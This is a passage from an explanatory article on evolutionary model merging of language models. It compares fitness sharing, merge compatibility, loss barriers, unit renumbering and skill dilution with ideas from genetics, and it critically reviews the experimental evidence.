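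A pool that keeps only the highest scorers soon fills up with similar models. M2N2 counters this by making models compete for a limited supply of fitness on each question:

fitness of model i = Σⱼ cⱼ sᵢⱼ / zⱼ

Here sᵢⱼ is the model's score on question j, zⱼ is the pool's total score on that question, and cⱼ is the fitness available for that question, which is 1 when answers are either right or wrong. If ten models solve such a question, each receives 0.1, while a model that solves it alone receives 1. A model that is the only one to solve five questions therefore ranks above a model that solves forty questions, each also solved by nine others.

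The third element, attraction, is a rule for choosing mates. The program draws the first parent according to fitness, then favours a second parent that succeeds where the first one fails:

attraction of B for A = Σⱼ (cⱼ / zⱼ) × max(sⱼ(B) − sⱼ(A), 0)

Suppose B solves three questions that A does not. Only B solves the first, two models solve the second, and four solve the third. B's attraction is then 1 + ½ + ¼ = 1.75, and questions that A already solves add nothing to it.

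Abrantes and colleagues tested the method on two descendants of Meta's Llama-2-7B, one specialised in mathematics and the other in agent tasks such as shopping on a simulated website. They then repeated the test with parts of the method removed. Each search used 1,000 evaluations, and the scores are averages over three runs.

| Model or method | Mathematics | Web shopping | Average, with spread between runs |
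|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical parent | 74.22 | 0.00 | 37.11 |
| Agent parent | 6.29 | 88.88 | 47.59 |
| M2N2 | 40.16 | 86.81 | 63.49 ± 0.63 |
| M2N2 without attraction | 40.34 | 85.75 | 63.04 ± 1.14 |
| M2N2 without split points | 34.34 | 87.95 | 61.15 ± 1.34 |
| Ordinary genetic algorithm | 32.20 | 87.91 | 60.05 ± 0.48 |
| CMA-ES, one share per layer | 47.19 | 50.93 | 49.06 ± 1.31 |

Removing the split points lowered the score by 2.3 points. Removing attraction lowered it by less than half a point, which is within the spread between runs, so this experiment does not show that attraction helps. The child kept 98% of the agent's shopping score but only 54% of the specialist's mathematics score.

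Selection and testing used different shopping tasks and different mathematics problems. But the mathematics problems used for selection came from the training portion of GSM8K, which Akiba and colleagues had abandoned because mathematical models had trained on it. If this specialist had also trained on it, its descendants may have looked better at mathematics during selection than they were.

The effect of competition is clearest in a smaller experiment, in which the researchers evolved networks with 19,210 weights to recognise handwritten digits, starting from random weights. An ordinary genetic algorithm improved faster with crossover than without it for about the first 12,000 steps, but then stalled at a lower accuracy because crossover had made the models too similar. M2N2 kept its models diverse for longer and achieved the highest accuracy of the merging methods. When the researchers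 weakened the competition, progress stopped earlier. Recombination therefore sped up adaptation at first and slowed it later unless something maintained diversity. Split points and attraction made little difference here, although both helped when evolution started from two trained networks that could each recognise half of the digits.

Traits that the fitness test doesn't measure can survive or decline. Abrantes and colleagues also merged image generators and selected the children using only Japanese captions, yet the final model responded well to English. In Akiba and colleagues' experiment, the evolved merge had a higher average than its Japanese parent over the nine tasks but scored lower on a test of logical inference in Japanese, 65.7 against 72.1.

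### Making fitness tests cheaper

Merging takes little computation, but testing every child model on the fitness questions takes a lot. Mencattini and colleagues estimate that testing 1,000 child models on 1,000 questions each would take 62 days on one NVIDIA 4090, a consumer graphics card. Their method, MERGE³, tests each model on a random sample of 20 to 100 questions and estimates how it would have done on the rest.

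The estimate relies on item response theory, which designers of school and university admission tests use to separate a person's ability from the difficulty of the questions. The probability that model m answers question i correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−αᵢ·γₘ + βᵢ))

where γₘ is a list of the model's abilities, αᵢ states which abilities the question requires, and βᵢ is its difficulty. Mencattini and colleagues measure the parents' abilities beforehand and assume that the child's are a weighted sum of them, γ = λ₁γ₁ + λ₂γ₂. The sample then only has to determine the two weights.

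The formula applies blending inheritance to skills. When the weights add up to 1, it puts the child's chance of success on every question between its parents' chances. The researchers acknowledge that interference between parents can break this assumption, but their estimates for six merged models were more accurate than those from the standard version of the theory.

MERGE³ evaluated 175 candidates for mathematics in Japanese. With 100 questions per candidate, this took 21 hours and the best child scored 42%. With 20 questions, it took about 10 hours and the best child scored 34%. Sakana AI's evolved model scored 49% on the same test, so the time saved came with lower accuracy. The final test excluded the questions used to score the candidates, but Mencattini and colleagues had measured the parents' abilities on the full set, so the parents' results on the test questions could have influenced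 which children survived.

The method also worked with several goals at once. Mencattini and colleagues merged models specialized in Italian, English, German and Dutch, and measured fitness with 20 science questions in each language. The merged model beat each specialist in its own language, by margins ranging from 4 points in English to 19 in Dutch.

Minut and colleagues built these shortcuts into the Mergenetic library, which offers 19 evolutionary algorithms and six merging rules and runs on a single graphics card. Making fewer candidates also saves time. Song and Zheng report that Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to predict which recipe is most worth trying next, produces competitive merges with far fewer tests than evolutionary search, especially when the only settings are the parents' shares.

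### Kinship and stagnation

When merged models become parents in later merges, the pool gradually fills with relatives. Hu and colleagues usually calculate model kinship as the correlation between two models' task vectors. A value near 0 means the models' weights have changed from the base model in unrelated ways, and a value of 1 means they have changed in the same pattern. For more than two parents, kinship is the average over all pairs.

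They compare it with the merge gain, which is the child's average score minus the mean of its parents' average scores. A positive gain doesn't mean the child outscores both parents. If the parents score 60 and 70 and the child scores 66, the gain is 1 point, but the child still scores below the better parent.

Among merges of Mistral-7B descendants that users had published, kinship and gain had a correlation of −0.50, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Kinship's correlation with the absolute size of the gain was −0.59, which was statistically significant. Kinship thus predicts how much a merge will change the average score better than it predicts whether the score will rise or fall.

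Hu and colleagues also followed a line of 14 successive merges by users, over which the average score rose from 73.63 to 76.86. In the last six merges, the parents' kinship was between 0.93 and 0.99, and no child scored more than 0.25 points above its parents' mean.

Their controlled experiment produced the same pattern. They repeatedly merged every pair among the three best models in the pool. The best founder averaged 66.28 on three tests, the best first-generation model 66.84, and the best second-generation model 68.72. Later generations, whose parents had a kinship of at least 0.93, brought no improvement. When the researchers added one merge per generation between the best model and the model least related to it, the best score reached 69.13 by the fifth generation.

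This improvement of 0.41 points is weak evidence for choosing distant mates. Hu and colleagues appear to have used the same three tests to select models and to report results, so some of the gain may come from picking models that happened to score well. The extra merges also gave more chances for a lucky score. Merging randomly chosen models reached 68.55, only slightly less than always merging the best ones.

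Stagnation is likely in any case, for a geometric reason. Suppose two founders' task vectors have the same length and are at right angles, so their kinship, measured by the cosine of the angle between them, is 0. Their average has a kinship of 0.71 with each founder. If that child is averaged with one of the founders, the grandchild's kinship with that founder is 0.95. Each cross with the same founder halves the distance to it, so after five crosses the distance is a thirty-second of the original, the same fraction as in Jenkin's argument against blending inheritance.

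Averaging also keeps every descendant within the space between the founders. With three founders, that space is a triangle, and no number of generations can produce a model outside it. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Model Merging to Evolution* that the same limit holds for any number of founders, provided that each model's share of the average is not negative and the shares add up to 1. Adding task vectors in full can produce a model outside the triangle, but the result is still the base plus a combination of the founders' task vectors. Once the search has found the best point available, further progress needs new variation, either from random changes to the weights or from training the lineages between merges.

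### Adding new variation

Abrantes and colleagues left mutation out of their experiments with large models because random changes to the weights did not work well. Wang and colleagues found such changes useful after merging. Their method, MERGEvolve, starts from a weighted merge of ten adapters for Gemma 2, a small language model from Google. In each of ten rounds, it tries ten sets of small random changes and moves the weights towards those that raised the score. The researchers used 200 questions per task for selection and separate questions for testing.

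The results on DROP, a test of reading comprehension, suggest that mixing and selection can depend heavily on each other. The best single adapter scored 30.4, and the random search starting from it ended at 29.8. A weighted average of the adapters scored 22.6, but MERGEvolve, which combines merging with the search, reached 37.0. Final scores on five tests were 13.58% higher on average with ten different adapters than with ten copies of the best one.

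Wang and colleagues list a scaling coefficient of 0.00001, which their formula applies to both the merge and the search. Taken literally, these settings would make the starting point almost identical to the base model, so it is unclear how much of the result is due to mixing.

They also report that the evolved model solved some questions that all ten adapters had gotten wrong. On ARC, a multiple-choice science test, it solved 13.95% of these questions, but guessing could do as well, since most ARC questions have four options. On MATH, where guessing rarely helps, it solved 2.26%.

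*EvoGM* (2026) replaces hand-designed mutation with a trained generator that proposes new recipes, and uses the best merges as parents for the next round.

Dai, Meinardus and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*, evolve the tasks used to test fitness along with the models. Their method, AC/DC, uses merging as crossover and small random changes to the merged weights as mutation. A larger language model writes new tasks and makes them harder or easier depending on how well the population performs. Selection favours models that solve different tasks from those solved by higher-scoring models. The researchers measure the resulting team's coverage, which is the share of questions that at least one member answers correctly.

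Dai and colleagues selected the teams on the generated tasks and tested them on public benchmarks. Across four base models, teams of eight covered 10.19% more than a single larger model on average. But the teams had eight attempts at each question and the larger model had one. When they also gave an ordinary fine-tuned model of the same size eight attempts, the evolved teams' advantage shrank to 2.04%.

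## What makes two models fit or unfit to merge?

Developers running an evolutionary search learn whether two parent models suit each other only by merging them and testing the child. They could skip many of those tests if they could predict which pairs would merge well. Researchers first tried to predict this from the positions of the parents' weights, but recent experiments suggest that, for models from the same family, the parents' behaviour is a better guide.

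### Loss barriers

Training reduces a number called the loss, which measures how wrong a model's outputs are. To find out whether two models will average well, researchers compute the loss of the mixtures between them, from all parent A to all parent B. The loss barrier is the highest loss along this line minus the parents' average loss:

barrier = max L((1 − t)θ_A + tθ_B) − ½[L(θ_A) + L(θ_B)]

Here L is the loss and t is parent B's share of the mixture, from 0 to 1. If both parents have a loss of 0.2 and the worst mixture has a loss of 0.9, the barrier is 0.7. Two models with a barrier close to zero are called "linearly mode connected".

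In a common picture, the loss is the height of a landscape in which each location is one setting of all the weights. Training moves a model downhill into a valley, or basin. A straight line between two models stays low if they are in the same basin but crosses a ridge if they are not. In that case, their average may lie on top of the ridge, where the loss is high.

Whether two models share a basin depends largely on how much training they have in common. *The Non-Local Model Merging Problem* (Sharma, Roy and Dziugaite, 2024) describes a 2020 finding by Frankle and colleagues about copies of a network that train separately on the same data in different random orders. Copies that separate after an early stage of training end up in the same basin, but for most large networks, copies that separate at the very start do not. Two fine-tunes of one base share all of pretraining, which is far more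 than an early stage.

Sharma and colleagues found the same contrast in VGG16, an image-recognition network. Two specialists fine-tuned from one pretrained network shared a basin, but specialists from separate pretraining runs lay in different basins, and standard merging methods worked poorly on them.

However, a low barrier doesn't guarantee a good merge. Suppose each parent has a loss of 0.1 on its own task and 1.5 on the other parent's task, averaging 0.8. A child with a loss of 0.7 on both tasks is better on average than either parent, and the barrier can be zero, but the child is much worse at each task than the parent that specializes in it.

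### Renumbering the hidden units

Separate training runs end in different basins partly because a network's internal units, or hidden units, have no fixed order, which is the numbering problem mentioned earlier. A network with two hidden units is enough to show how this affects a merge. The network returns the absolute value of its input, so 3 and −3 both give 3. Each unit multiplies the input by its incoming weight and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The network then adds the two outputs.

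| Network | Incoming weight, unit 1 | Incoming weight, unit 2 | Output for 3 | Output for −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | 3 | 3 |
| B | −1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Average of A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average after swapping B's units | 1 | −1 | 3 | 3 |

Models A and B compute the same function, but their units are in opposite order, so averaging the models destroys the ability completely. Swapping B's units doesn't change what B computes, and the averaged model then works perfectly.

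Real networks have far more possible orders. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) puts the number at about 10³⁴⁹⁸ for a network with three layers of 512 units, while an upper estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe is 10⁸². The random starting values of a training run determine which order it ends up with, as GLADIA explains. Fine-tunes of one base avoid the problem because they all start with the base's order.

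Git Re-Basin is a set of three methods for finding an order of B's units that matches A's. The first runs both networks on the same data and pairs units that respond alike. The second, weight matching, needs no data and pairs units with similar weights. It looks for the reorderings P₁, P₂ and so on that maximise

Σ ⟨W_ℓ(A), P_ℓ W_ℓ(B) P_ℓ₋₁ᵀ⟩

where W_ℓ holds the weights of layer ℓ, and the angle brackets mean multiplying corresponding weights and adding up the results. P_ℓ reorders the units of layer ℓ, while P_ℓ₋₁ᵀ makes sure that each unit still receives its inputs from the right units below. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that no fast method can solve this exactly for networks with more than two layers, unless a famous conjecture in computer science is wrong. Their program therefore improves one layer at a time while holding the others fixed, and stops when no layer improves further.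 This takes from seconds to a few minutes. The third method trains the reordering itself to reduce the loss of the average, which gives the best results but costs much more.

All three methods removed the barrier between separately trained networks that recognise handwritten digits. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, weight matching removed the barrier between networks of a common design called ResNet, but only when the layers were much wider than usual. On the larger and more varied ImageNet, the barrier fell by 67%, and Ainsworth and colleagues suspect that wider networks would do better there too. Their methods fail in some cases, including on narrow networks and networks early in training. They also constructed, without ordinary training, a pair of small networks that no reordering can connect.

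In another experiment, they trained two networks on different mixtures of the same hundred classes of photographs. One was trained on 20% of the examples from the first fifty classes and 80% of those from the rest, and the other on the reverse. After matching, the merged network had a lower loss on the full set of classes than either parent, but it was not more accurate than both. Running both parents and combining their outputs worked better than merging them.

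### What renumbering leaves behind

Renumbering helps less when the parents specialise in different tasks. Sharma and colleagues matched the units of two separately pretrained VGG16 networks, applied the same renumbering to the specialists fine-tuned from them, and merged the specialists. Performance improved only moderately and remained much worse than when the merged specialists shared a common base.

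Part of the remaining gap comes from "variance collapse", in which the merged network's units vary less from input to input than the parents' units do. Averaging has this effect whenever matched units are imperfectly correlated. If two units have the same variance and a correlation of 0.6, their average has 80% of that variance, and later layers receive a weaker signal than they were trained on. Sharma and colleagues rescaled and shifted the merged network's signals to match each specialist's, which improved the results considerably. But the correction differs for each task, so whoever uses the merged model has to know which task an input belongs to, as a router does.

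To merge more than two separately trained networks, Git Re-Basin matches each network to the average of the others. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that this average may lie on a ridge, because those networks do not yet share a basin. It instead proposes merging networks in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, and so on.

Size no longer appears to be a fundamental obstacle. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, adjust both endpoints of the line instead of only one and report near-zero barriers between medium-sized language models and small ones between models with billions of parameters. They measured these barriers on general text, which does not show whether a specialist's skill survives a merge. Renumbering also requires both networks to have the same layout, so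 it cannot by itself connect models of different architectures.

### Conflicting conventions

The order of the units is rarely a problem for two models from one family, yet some of their merges still fail. One possible explanation comes from biology. Populations that live apart for long enough become reproductively isolated, meaning they can no longer produce working offspring together. In the classic account, named after Bateson, Dobzhansky and Muller, no single change has to be harmful. One population acquires a new version of gene A and the other a new version of gene B, and both do well. A hybrid inherits both new versions, which have never occurred together before and may not work together. Because any two changes could clash, the number of possible clashes grows roughly with the square of the number of changes.

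If models behaved in the same way, long separate training would eventually stop two lineages from merging. Gilestro tested this on small image classifiers with two hidden layers of 512 units each, aligning each pair before averaging their weights. The alignment combined Git Re-Basin's weight matching with a correction for scale, because doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. The barrier is how many more errors the averaged network makes than its parents.

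Two networks that had learned the same task from different random starts had a barrier of 0.04, which alignment reduced to 0.001. In a second test, the parents had learned conflicting labels for some of the same images. Alignment reduced their barrier only from 0.502 to 0.497, and the merged network was useless. As Gilestro increased the share of classes with conflicting labels, the merged network's accuracy fell from 97% to 3%.

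Some of this damage is unavoidable, because a model can't give two different answers to the same input. When the parents' answers differ, the child can match at most one of them. It could still match one parent consistently, but in a similar test on language models, a model merged by averaging scored below both parents. The parents were specialists that had learned opposite conventions for requests such as "sort this list", which don't state a direction. At full conflict, the merged model scored 0.02, 0.12 and 0.16 in three training runs, whereas either parent scored between 0.23 and 0.25.

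Long separate training did not make models harder to merge. Gilestro trained pairs of image classifiers, each on classes that its partner lacked, for up to 6.4 times as long as the original training. Each parent forgot the other's classes and scored about 50% overall, but their merged child scored 95.5% however long they had trained apart, and the barrier remaining after alignment was zero. Language models trained on unrelated tasks merged better after twelve passes through the data than after one. The child's score on the parents' tasks rose from 0.76 to 0.95.

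These experiments show that conflict is enough to ruin a merge and that distance alone does not always ruin one. They are weaker evidence that isolation never arises without conflict. Each result comes from about three runs, the image classifiers are tiny by current standards, and the separate training may have been too short for harmless changes to start clashing. The alignment method may also have missed a better match, so the remaining barriers are upper limits.

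### Predicting a bad merge from the parents

If conflict causes most of the damage, giving both parents the same questions should reveal a bad match before the merge. Gilestro tried this on 39 pairs of adapters for Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of language models. The adapters had learned list puzzles, string puzzles or arithmetic. Some pairs had learned contradictory conventions, some had trained for longer on different tasks, and some had trained on the same questions with the same convention.

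Gilestro compared six measurements taken before the merge with the merge penalty, which is the parents' average score, each on the task it was trained for, minus the merged model's average score on the same tasks. If one parent scores 0.9 on lists, the other scores 0.8 on arithmetic, and the merged model scores 0.7 on both, the penalty is 0.85 − 0.70 = 0.15.

The share of questions that the parents answered differently had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the penalty, where 1 would mean that disagreement and penalty rank the pairs identically and 0 would mean no relationship. When the prediction was tested on a type of pair that it had not used, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.40. Counting only the questions on which both parents were confident gave almost the same correlation, 0.46, although Gilestro had expected it to work better.

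Measurements of the weights did worse, though the first set of pairs suggested otherwise. Those pairs varied only in conflict and training length, and the best predictor was the cosine between the parents' weight changes, which had a correlation of 0.60 with the penalty. Parents with more similar changes apparently merged worse. But the conflicting parents had also trained on the same questions, which makes weight changes similar whether or not the answers agree. After Gilestro added pairs that shared questions without conflicting, the correlation fell to 0.03.

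The same doubt applies to other studies that predict merge results from weight changes, including the work on model kinship, which also found that more closely related parents tended to gain less from merging. Closely related published models may share training data as well as ancestors.

The 39 pairs in the test represent only 13 types, with three training runs of each. At this sample size, the differences between predictors are not statistically significant, so the data do not prove that asking questions predicts better than measuring weights. A rank correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the penalty rankings. That could help a developer avoid the worst partners, but not predict the score of a particular merge. All the pairs used artificial tasks and adapters for one family of base models, and no language model in the study had more than seven billion parameters.

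### Merging collapse

Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, studied larger merges and also found that behaviour predicts failure better than weights do. They fine-tuned eight language models of 300 million to 14 billion parameters separately on each of eight standard language tasks, then merged each model's eight specialists using five rules. They also merged published adapters for Mistral-7B in 25 random groups of eight.

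The average loss hides large differences between tasks. When Cao and colleagues averaged the specialists made from the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, accuracy at judging whether a film review is positive fell only from 97.1% to 95.1%. On WNLI, a test of what pronouns refer to, it fell from 84.5% to 12.7%. They call such failures merging collapse. In two thirds of the adapter groups, performance on at least one task fell more than 30% below the specialist's, and only one group stayed within 10% on every task.

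When performance on a task collapsed after merging, changing the merging rule rarely restored it. The choice of task had a highly significant effect on the size of the loss, but the choice of rule had no significant effect. This result understates the rule's importance in one respect, because DARE did far worse than the other rules on several models. On Llama 3.1-8B, its average loss was 66%, compared with 22% for plain averaging.

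To look for a cause, Cao and colleagues merged all 28 possible pairs of the specialists made from a smaller Qwen2.5. Four measures of conflict between the weights, including the cosine and the share of changes with opposite signs, had no significant correlation with the loss. The researchers also gave both parents the same inputs and compared their hidden states, the numbers a model computes internally on the way to an answer. The distance between the parents' hidden states correlated significantly with the loss for every merging rule except DARE.

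They also offer a geometric reason. If two parents represent the same sentence by points a distance Δ apart, no child's point can be closer than Δ/2 to both, because the midpoint is already Δ/2 from each. This resembles the argument about conflicting answers but concerns internal representations. A child can differ from its parents internally and still answer correctly, so only experiments can show whether a given distance causes collapse.

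The most useful evidence comes from an experiment in which Cao and colleagues replaced one adapter in a group of eight. Merging the original group with TIES had reduced performance on that adapter's task by 70.8%. When they replaced the adapter with others whose hidden states were closer to those of the rest of the group, the worst loss in the group fell to between 17.8% and 19.1%. Their correlations within groups are weaker evidence because each rests on only eight tasks, and one extreme case, such as WNLI, often accounts for much of the pattern.

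Conflicting conventions may also explain part of the collapse. WNLI questions have two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. A score of 12.7% is too low to be explained by guessing alone, and the model may be giving reversed answers or answers in the format of another task. This is only an inference from the score, since Cao and colleagues, unlike Gilestro's experiment, did not separate conflicting conventions from other differences between tasks.

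### The dispute over training length

Gilestro's finding that longer training improves merges contradicts two other studies. In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025) merged specialists trained for 2 to 2,048 steps, using a version of CLIP on eight image tasks and T5 on seven language tasks. Between 256 and 2,048 steps, the average accuracy of the fully fine-tuned image specialists rose from 88.4% to 90.0%. But when these specialists were merged by task arithmetic, TIES or DARE, the merged models were about 3 points less accurate at 2,048 steps than at 256.

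Horoi and colleagues trace the damage to examples that are unusual or possibly mislabelled. Specialists learn the easy examples early, and after the first 100 steps the hardest tenth accounts for more than half of the remaining loss. To measure memorisation, the researchers compared a model's confidence on an example after training with and without it. For the hardest examples, the difference grew from 0.21 at 256 steps to 0.45 at 2,048, while for easy ones it stayed close to zero. Memorising an odd example changes weights in ways that serve no other purpose, and the changes made by different specialists increasingly interfere with each other. More than half of the examples that the merged model forgot came from the hardest 30%. But removing the hardest examples from training made the merges worse, so specialists also learn something useful from them.

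Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, found that the effect of training the parents longer depends on the merging rule. They trained five adapters for each of three small Qwen 3.5 models and merged them at various stages of training, up to five times the usual stopping point, where loss on held-out data is lowest. By the end, models merged by plain averaging had lost 14 to 23 points. On mathematics with the largest model, the averaged model's score fell from 64.8% with barely trained parents to 20.3%. Merging with TIES instead scored 60.3% with barely trained parents, 54.9% at the usual stopping point, and 66.7% at three times that point.

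| Experiment | Parents per merge | Tasks | Effect of longer training on the merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilestro, adapters | 2 | Artificial tasks without conflict | Score rose from 0.76 to 0.95 |
| Horoi and colleagues, full fine-tuning | 7 or 8 | Standard image and language tasks | Plain averages held steady; other rules lost about 1 to 5 points from their peak |
| Horoi and colleagues, adapters | 7 or 8 | The same | Loss of 2 to 16 points from the peak, depending on the rule |
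| Kozodoi and colleagues, adapters | 5 | Mathematics, code, following instructions, multilingual questions | Plain averages lost 14 to 23 points; TIES improved |

Both studies that report harm found that long training hurts plain averages of adapters, but their results for TIES differ. To explain the difference, Kozodoi and colleagues point to their larger models, higher adapter rank and constant learning rate (the size of each training step). Rank is a plausible reason, because Horoi and colleagues found less damage at higher ranks. The learning rate is less convincing, because the T5 specialists also trained at a constant rate and still merged worse under TIES. Part of the reported benefit for TIES also comes from choosing the stopping point after seeing the test results. Kozodoi and colleagues compare the usual stopping point with the best of eight stages, chosen separately for each task,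 so their comparison can never show a loss.

Differences in the settings could explain much of the contrast with Gilestro. Adapter rank and model family are unlikely causes, because Kozodoi and colleagues also used rank-16 adapters on small Qwen models. The number of parents is a more likely cause, because averaging five parents dilutes each one's changes more than averaging two does, and adds interference from more specialists. Dilution alone can't account for the results, since it should leave a child's score between those of the base and its specialists. On the smallest Qwen model, the average of five specialists at their usual stopping point scored 20.6%, below the untouched base's 26.1%.

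The tasks also differ. Artificial puzzles follow a rule, so a specialist that trains on them for longer has few odd examples to memorise. Real data sets contain mislabelled examples and have their own answer formats, and longer training may fix both more firmly in each parent. Gilestro's language models may also have started from an earlier stage of learning. In the experiments of Horoi and colleagues, merges improved at first and declined only later, so twelve passes over an easy task could still fall within the period of improvement. Nobody has yet tested these explanations directly by varying the number of parents, the amount of conflict and the length of training in a single experiment.

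The studies also differ in what counts as failure. Horoi and colleagues mostly report performance drops of a few points, which are too small to amount to reproductive isolation. Averaging failed more severely in the Qwen experiment, but TIES could still combine heavily trained specialists from the same runs. Kozodoi and colleagues also measured the loss barriers between their specialists, which grew steadily with training but stayed below 0.35 even when training ran five times as long as usual. The specialists had therefore moved apart without leaving their common basin, and the choice of merging rule mattered more than the distance between them.

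### Do models behave like diverging bacteria?

In bacteria, distance matters directly. A bacterium usually builds foreign DNA into its chromosome by pairing it with a similar stretch of its own. The more the two sequences differ, the less often this succeeds, and the rate falls roughly exponentially as they diverge. Differences count even if they have no effect on any protein, because the pairing depends on the sequence and not on what the sequence does. (Plasmids are an exception, because they need no matching stretch.)

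Averaging two sets of weights with the same layout always produces a child, so merging has no equivalent of failed pairing. Any incompatibility shows up in how well the child works. Within a family, neither Gilestro nor Cao and colleagues detected a reliable relationship between the damage from merging and the distance or angle between the parents' weight changes. The growing barriers between the Qwen specialists are the closest parallel to a steady decline in compatibility with distance, but they did not determine whether a merge succeeded.

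The obstacle to merging separately pretrained models is present from the start rather than building up gradually. Two networks can perform the same task equally well, yet averaging their weights can produce a useless model unless someone first renumbers the units to match, as in the two-unit example. Bacteria, by contrast, cannot reorder a foreign genome to match their own.

How long ago two lineages split is therefore a poor guide to whether they can still merge. Two models trained separately for a long time on unrelated skills may merge well. But if even a short round of fine-tuning teaches one model to answer a question the opposite way from the other, the merge can fail on that question.

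## Do lineages that merge gain skills faster?

Two compatible models can produce a good child, but that doesn't show that merging helps over many generations. If the Fisher-Muller effect also holds for models, a population whose lineages merge should gain skills faster than one in which every lineage trains for each skill separately. The effect depends on offspring inheriting an improvement whole, and averaging their parents' weights doesn't guarantee that.

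### Competing improvements

When useful mutations arise in different asexual lineages, those lineages can only compete, but sexual reproduction can combine the mutations in one descendant. Muller (1932) concluded in *Some Genetic Aspects of Sex* that this gives sexual organisms an enormous advantage under almost any reasonable assumptions about mutation, selection and population size.

Crow and Kimura (1965), in *Evolution in Sexual and Asexual Populations*, turned this into a formula for how many times faster a sexual population accumulates useful mutations:

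ratio = (NU/s) × ln[N(e^(s/NU) − 1) + 1]

Here N is the size of the population, U is the chance that an individual acquires a useful mutation in one generation, and s is the average advantage of such a mutation. Suppose the advantage is 1% and one individual in a hundred million acquires a useful mutation each generation. In a population of 1,000, the ratio is 1.007. Sex makes almost no difference at that size because each mutation has time to spread through the whole population before the next one occurs. The ratio is 2.15 in a population of 100,000 and about 1,380 in a population of 100 million. Crow and Kimura don't take the largest values literally, since other factors would limit the speed first.

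Populations of AI models are tiny by this standard. But developers train skills into models on purpose, so useful changes can arise in every lineage in every generation. Even when there are only a few lineages, each can have improvements that the others lack.

Laboratory experiments with microbes support the theory. *Recombination Speeds Adaptation by Reducing Competition between Beneficial Mutations* (Cooper, 2007) compared populations of the bacterium *E. coli* that could exchange genes through a plasmid with populations that could not. Recombination sped up adaptation about three times as much at a high mutation rate as at a low one; useful mutations compete more often at the high rate. In yeast, sexual populations adapted nearly twice as fast as asexual ones over 1,000 generations, according to Harvard Magazine's *Why evolution favors sex*.

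### How averaging dilutes a skill

Bacteria and yeast pass on a gene whole or not at all. In *The Origin of Species*, the 1867 review that raised the problem of blending inheritance, Jenkin gave the example of an animal with twice the usual chance of survival. If it and its descendants mated with ordinary animals, its offspring would have one and a half times the usual chance, its grandchildren one and a quarter times, and its great-grandchildren one and an eighth. The descendants would become slightly more numerous while their advantage faded.

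Averaging weights follows the same arithmetic. Merging a model five times in a row, each time in equal parts with a model that lacks a change it carries, leaves 1/32 of that change. Averaging 32 models at once leaves the same fraction if only one of them carries the change.

Gilestro notes that later work showed Jenkin's argument fails, even under blending, if the same variation keeps arising. Similarly, when k of N parent models share the same change, their average keeps k/N of it, so a skill that many developers train for in the same way is much less likely to be diluted away than a rare one.

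Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*, measured the damage from merging using three published specialists made from the seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, one for writing code, one for using software tools and one for handling long documents. All three were trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts and often changes relatively few weights. The coding specialist differed from the base model in 3.2% of its weights, the tool specialist in 46.2% and the document specialist in 54.3%. Of the weights that had changed in the tool specialist, 40.8% were unchanged in both of the others.

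The researchers then added only these unshared changes to the base model, one specialist at a time. Each set improved performance on its own specialist's tasks and did almost no harm to performance on the other specialists' tasks. When they shrank the changes to a third of their size, as a plain average of three models would, much of the improvement disappeared.

The proposed remedy averages the changes that several parents share and keeps the unshared ones in full. Over twelve tests, the resulting model averaged 64.8, compared with 58.3 for task arithmetic. Giving each test to the specialist trained for that kind of task would have averaged 64.4, so the merge penalty was about zero. Running DARE before task arithmetic also limited the loss, with an average of 63.3. The new method's lead over task arithmetic was larger on a test that required calling several tools at once. The base model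 scored 55, the tool specialist 89 and the other two specialists about 50. Task arithmetic scored 69.5, keeping less than half of the tool specialist's gain over the base model, and the new method scored 91.5.

A skill can seem undamaged after one merge and fail after the next, because it need not shrink in proportion to the fine-tuned change in the weights. Suppose the base model scores a wrong answer one point above the right one, and fine-tuning raises the right answer's score by four points. Suppose also, for simplicity, that this gain shrinks in proportion to the weight change. If half of the change remains after a merge, the right answer is still one point ahead, and the merged model answers as well as the specialist. If only a fifth remains after the next merge, the right answer gains only 0.8 points, and the model gets the question wrong.

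Dilution also occurs when a child learns from its parents' outputs instead of inheriting their weights. Gilestro proves that, if an item of knowledge is rare enough, training on a mixture of several parents' outputs is no safer than training on those of one parent chosen at random. Suppose each of four parents has a one-in-four chance of knowing a fact, a parent that knows it mentions it in one output in a thousand, and the child sees a hundred outputs. The chance that the child sees the fact is about 2.4% either way. With four parents, the fact is more likely to be in the mixture but correspondingly rarer within it. For common items the mixture is safer, because the child doesn't depend on having drawn the right parent.

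### Keeping the skill whole

Jenkin also considered the opposite case, in which every descendant keeps the useful peculiarity in full, however little of the ancestor's blood it inherits. The descendants would then soon replace the old population. Routing among intact specialists comes close to this case.

Developers who want a single set of weights can also reduce dilution by selecting among many children, as in evolutionary merging, because some children receive most of the useful change. If the model carrying the change has a 90% share in each of five merges, 59% of the change remains, compared with 3% after five equal merges. The partner in each merge then contributes only a tenth of its own changes, so the method works best when a small contribution from the partner is enough.

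Gilestro compared selection among many candidate merges with a single blend with proportions fixed in advance. On difficult tasks, selection did better in every training run. In one run the fixed blend failed completely, but selection still found a working child.

### Skills that depend on each other

Muller's argument and the arithmetic of dilution are both based on the assumption that improvements are independent. Geneticists call it epistasis when the effect of one gene depends on which others accompany it. Muller assumed for simplicity that a mutation is equally useful in every combination, but he acknowledged that some combinations are worth far more than the sum of their parts.

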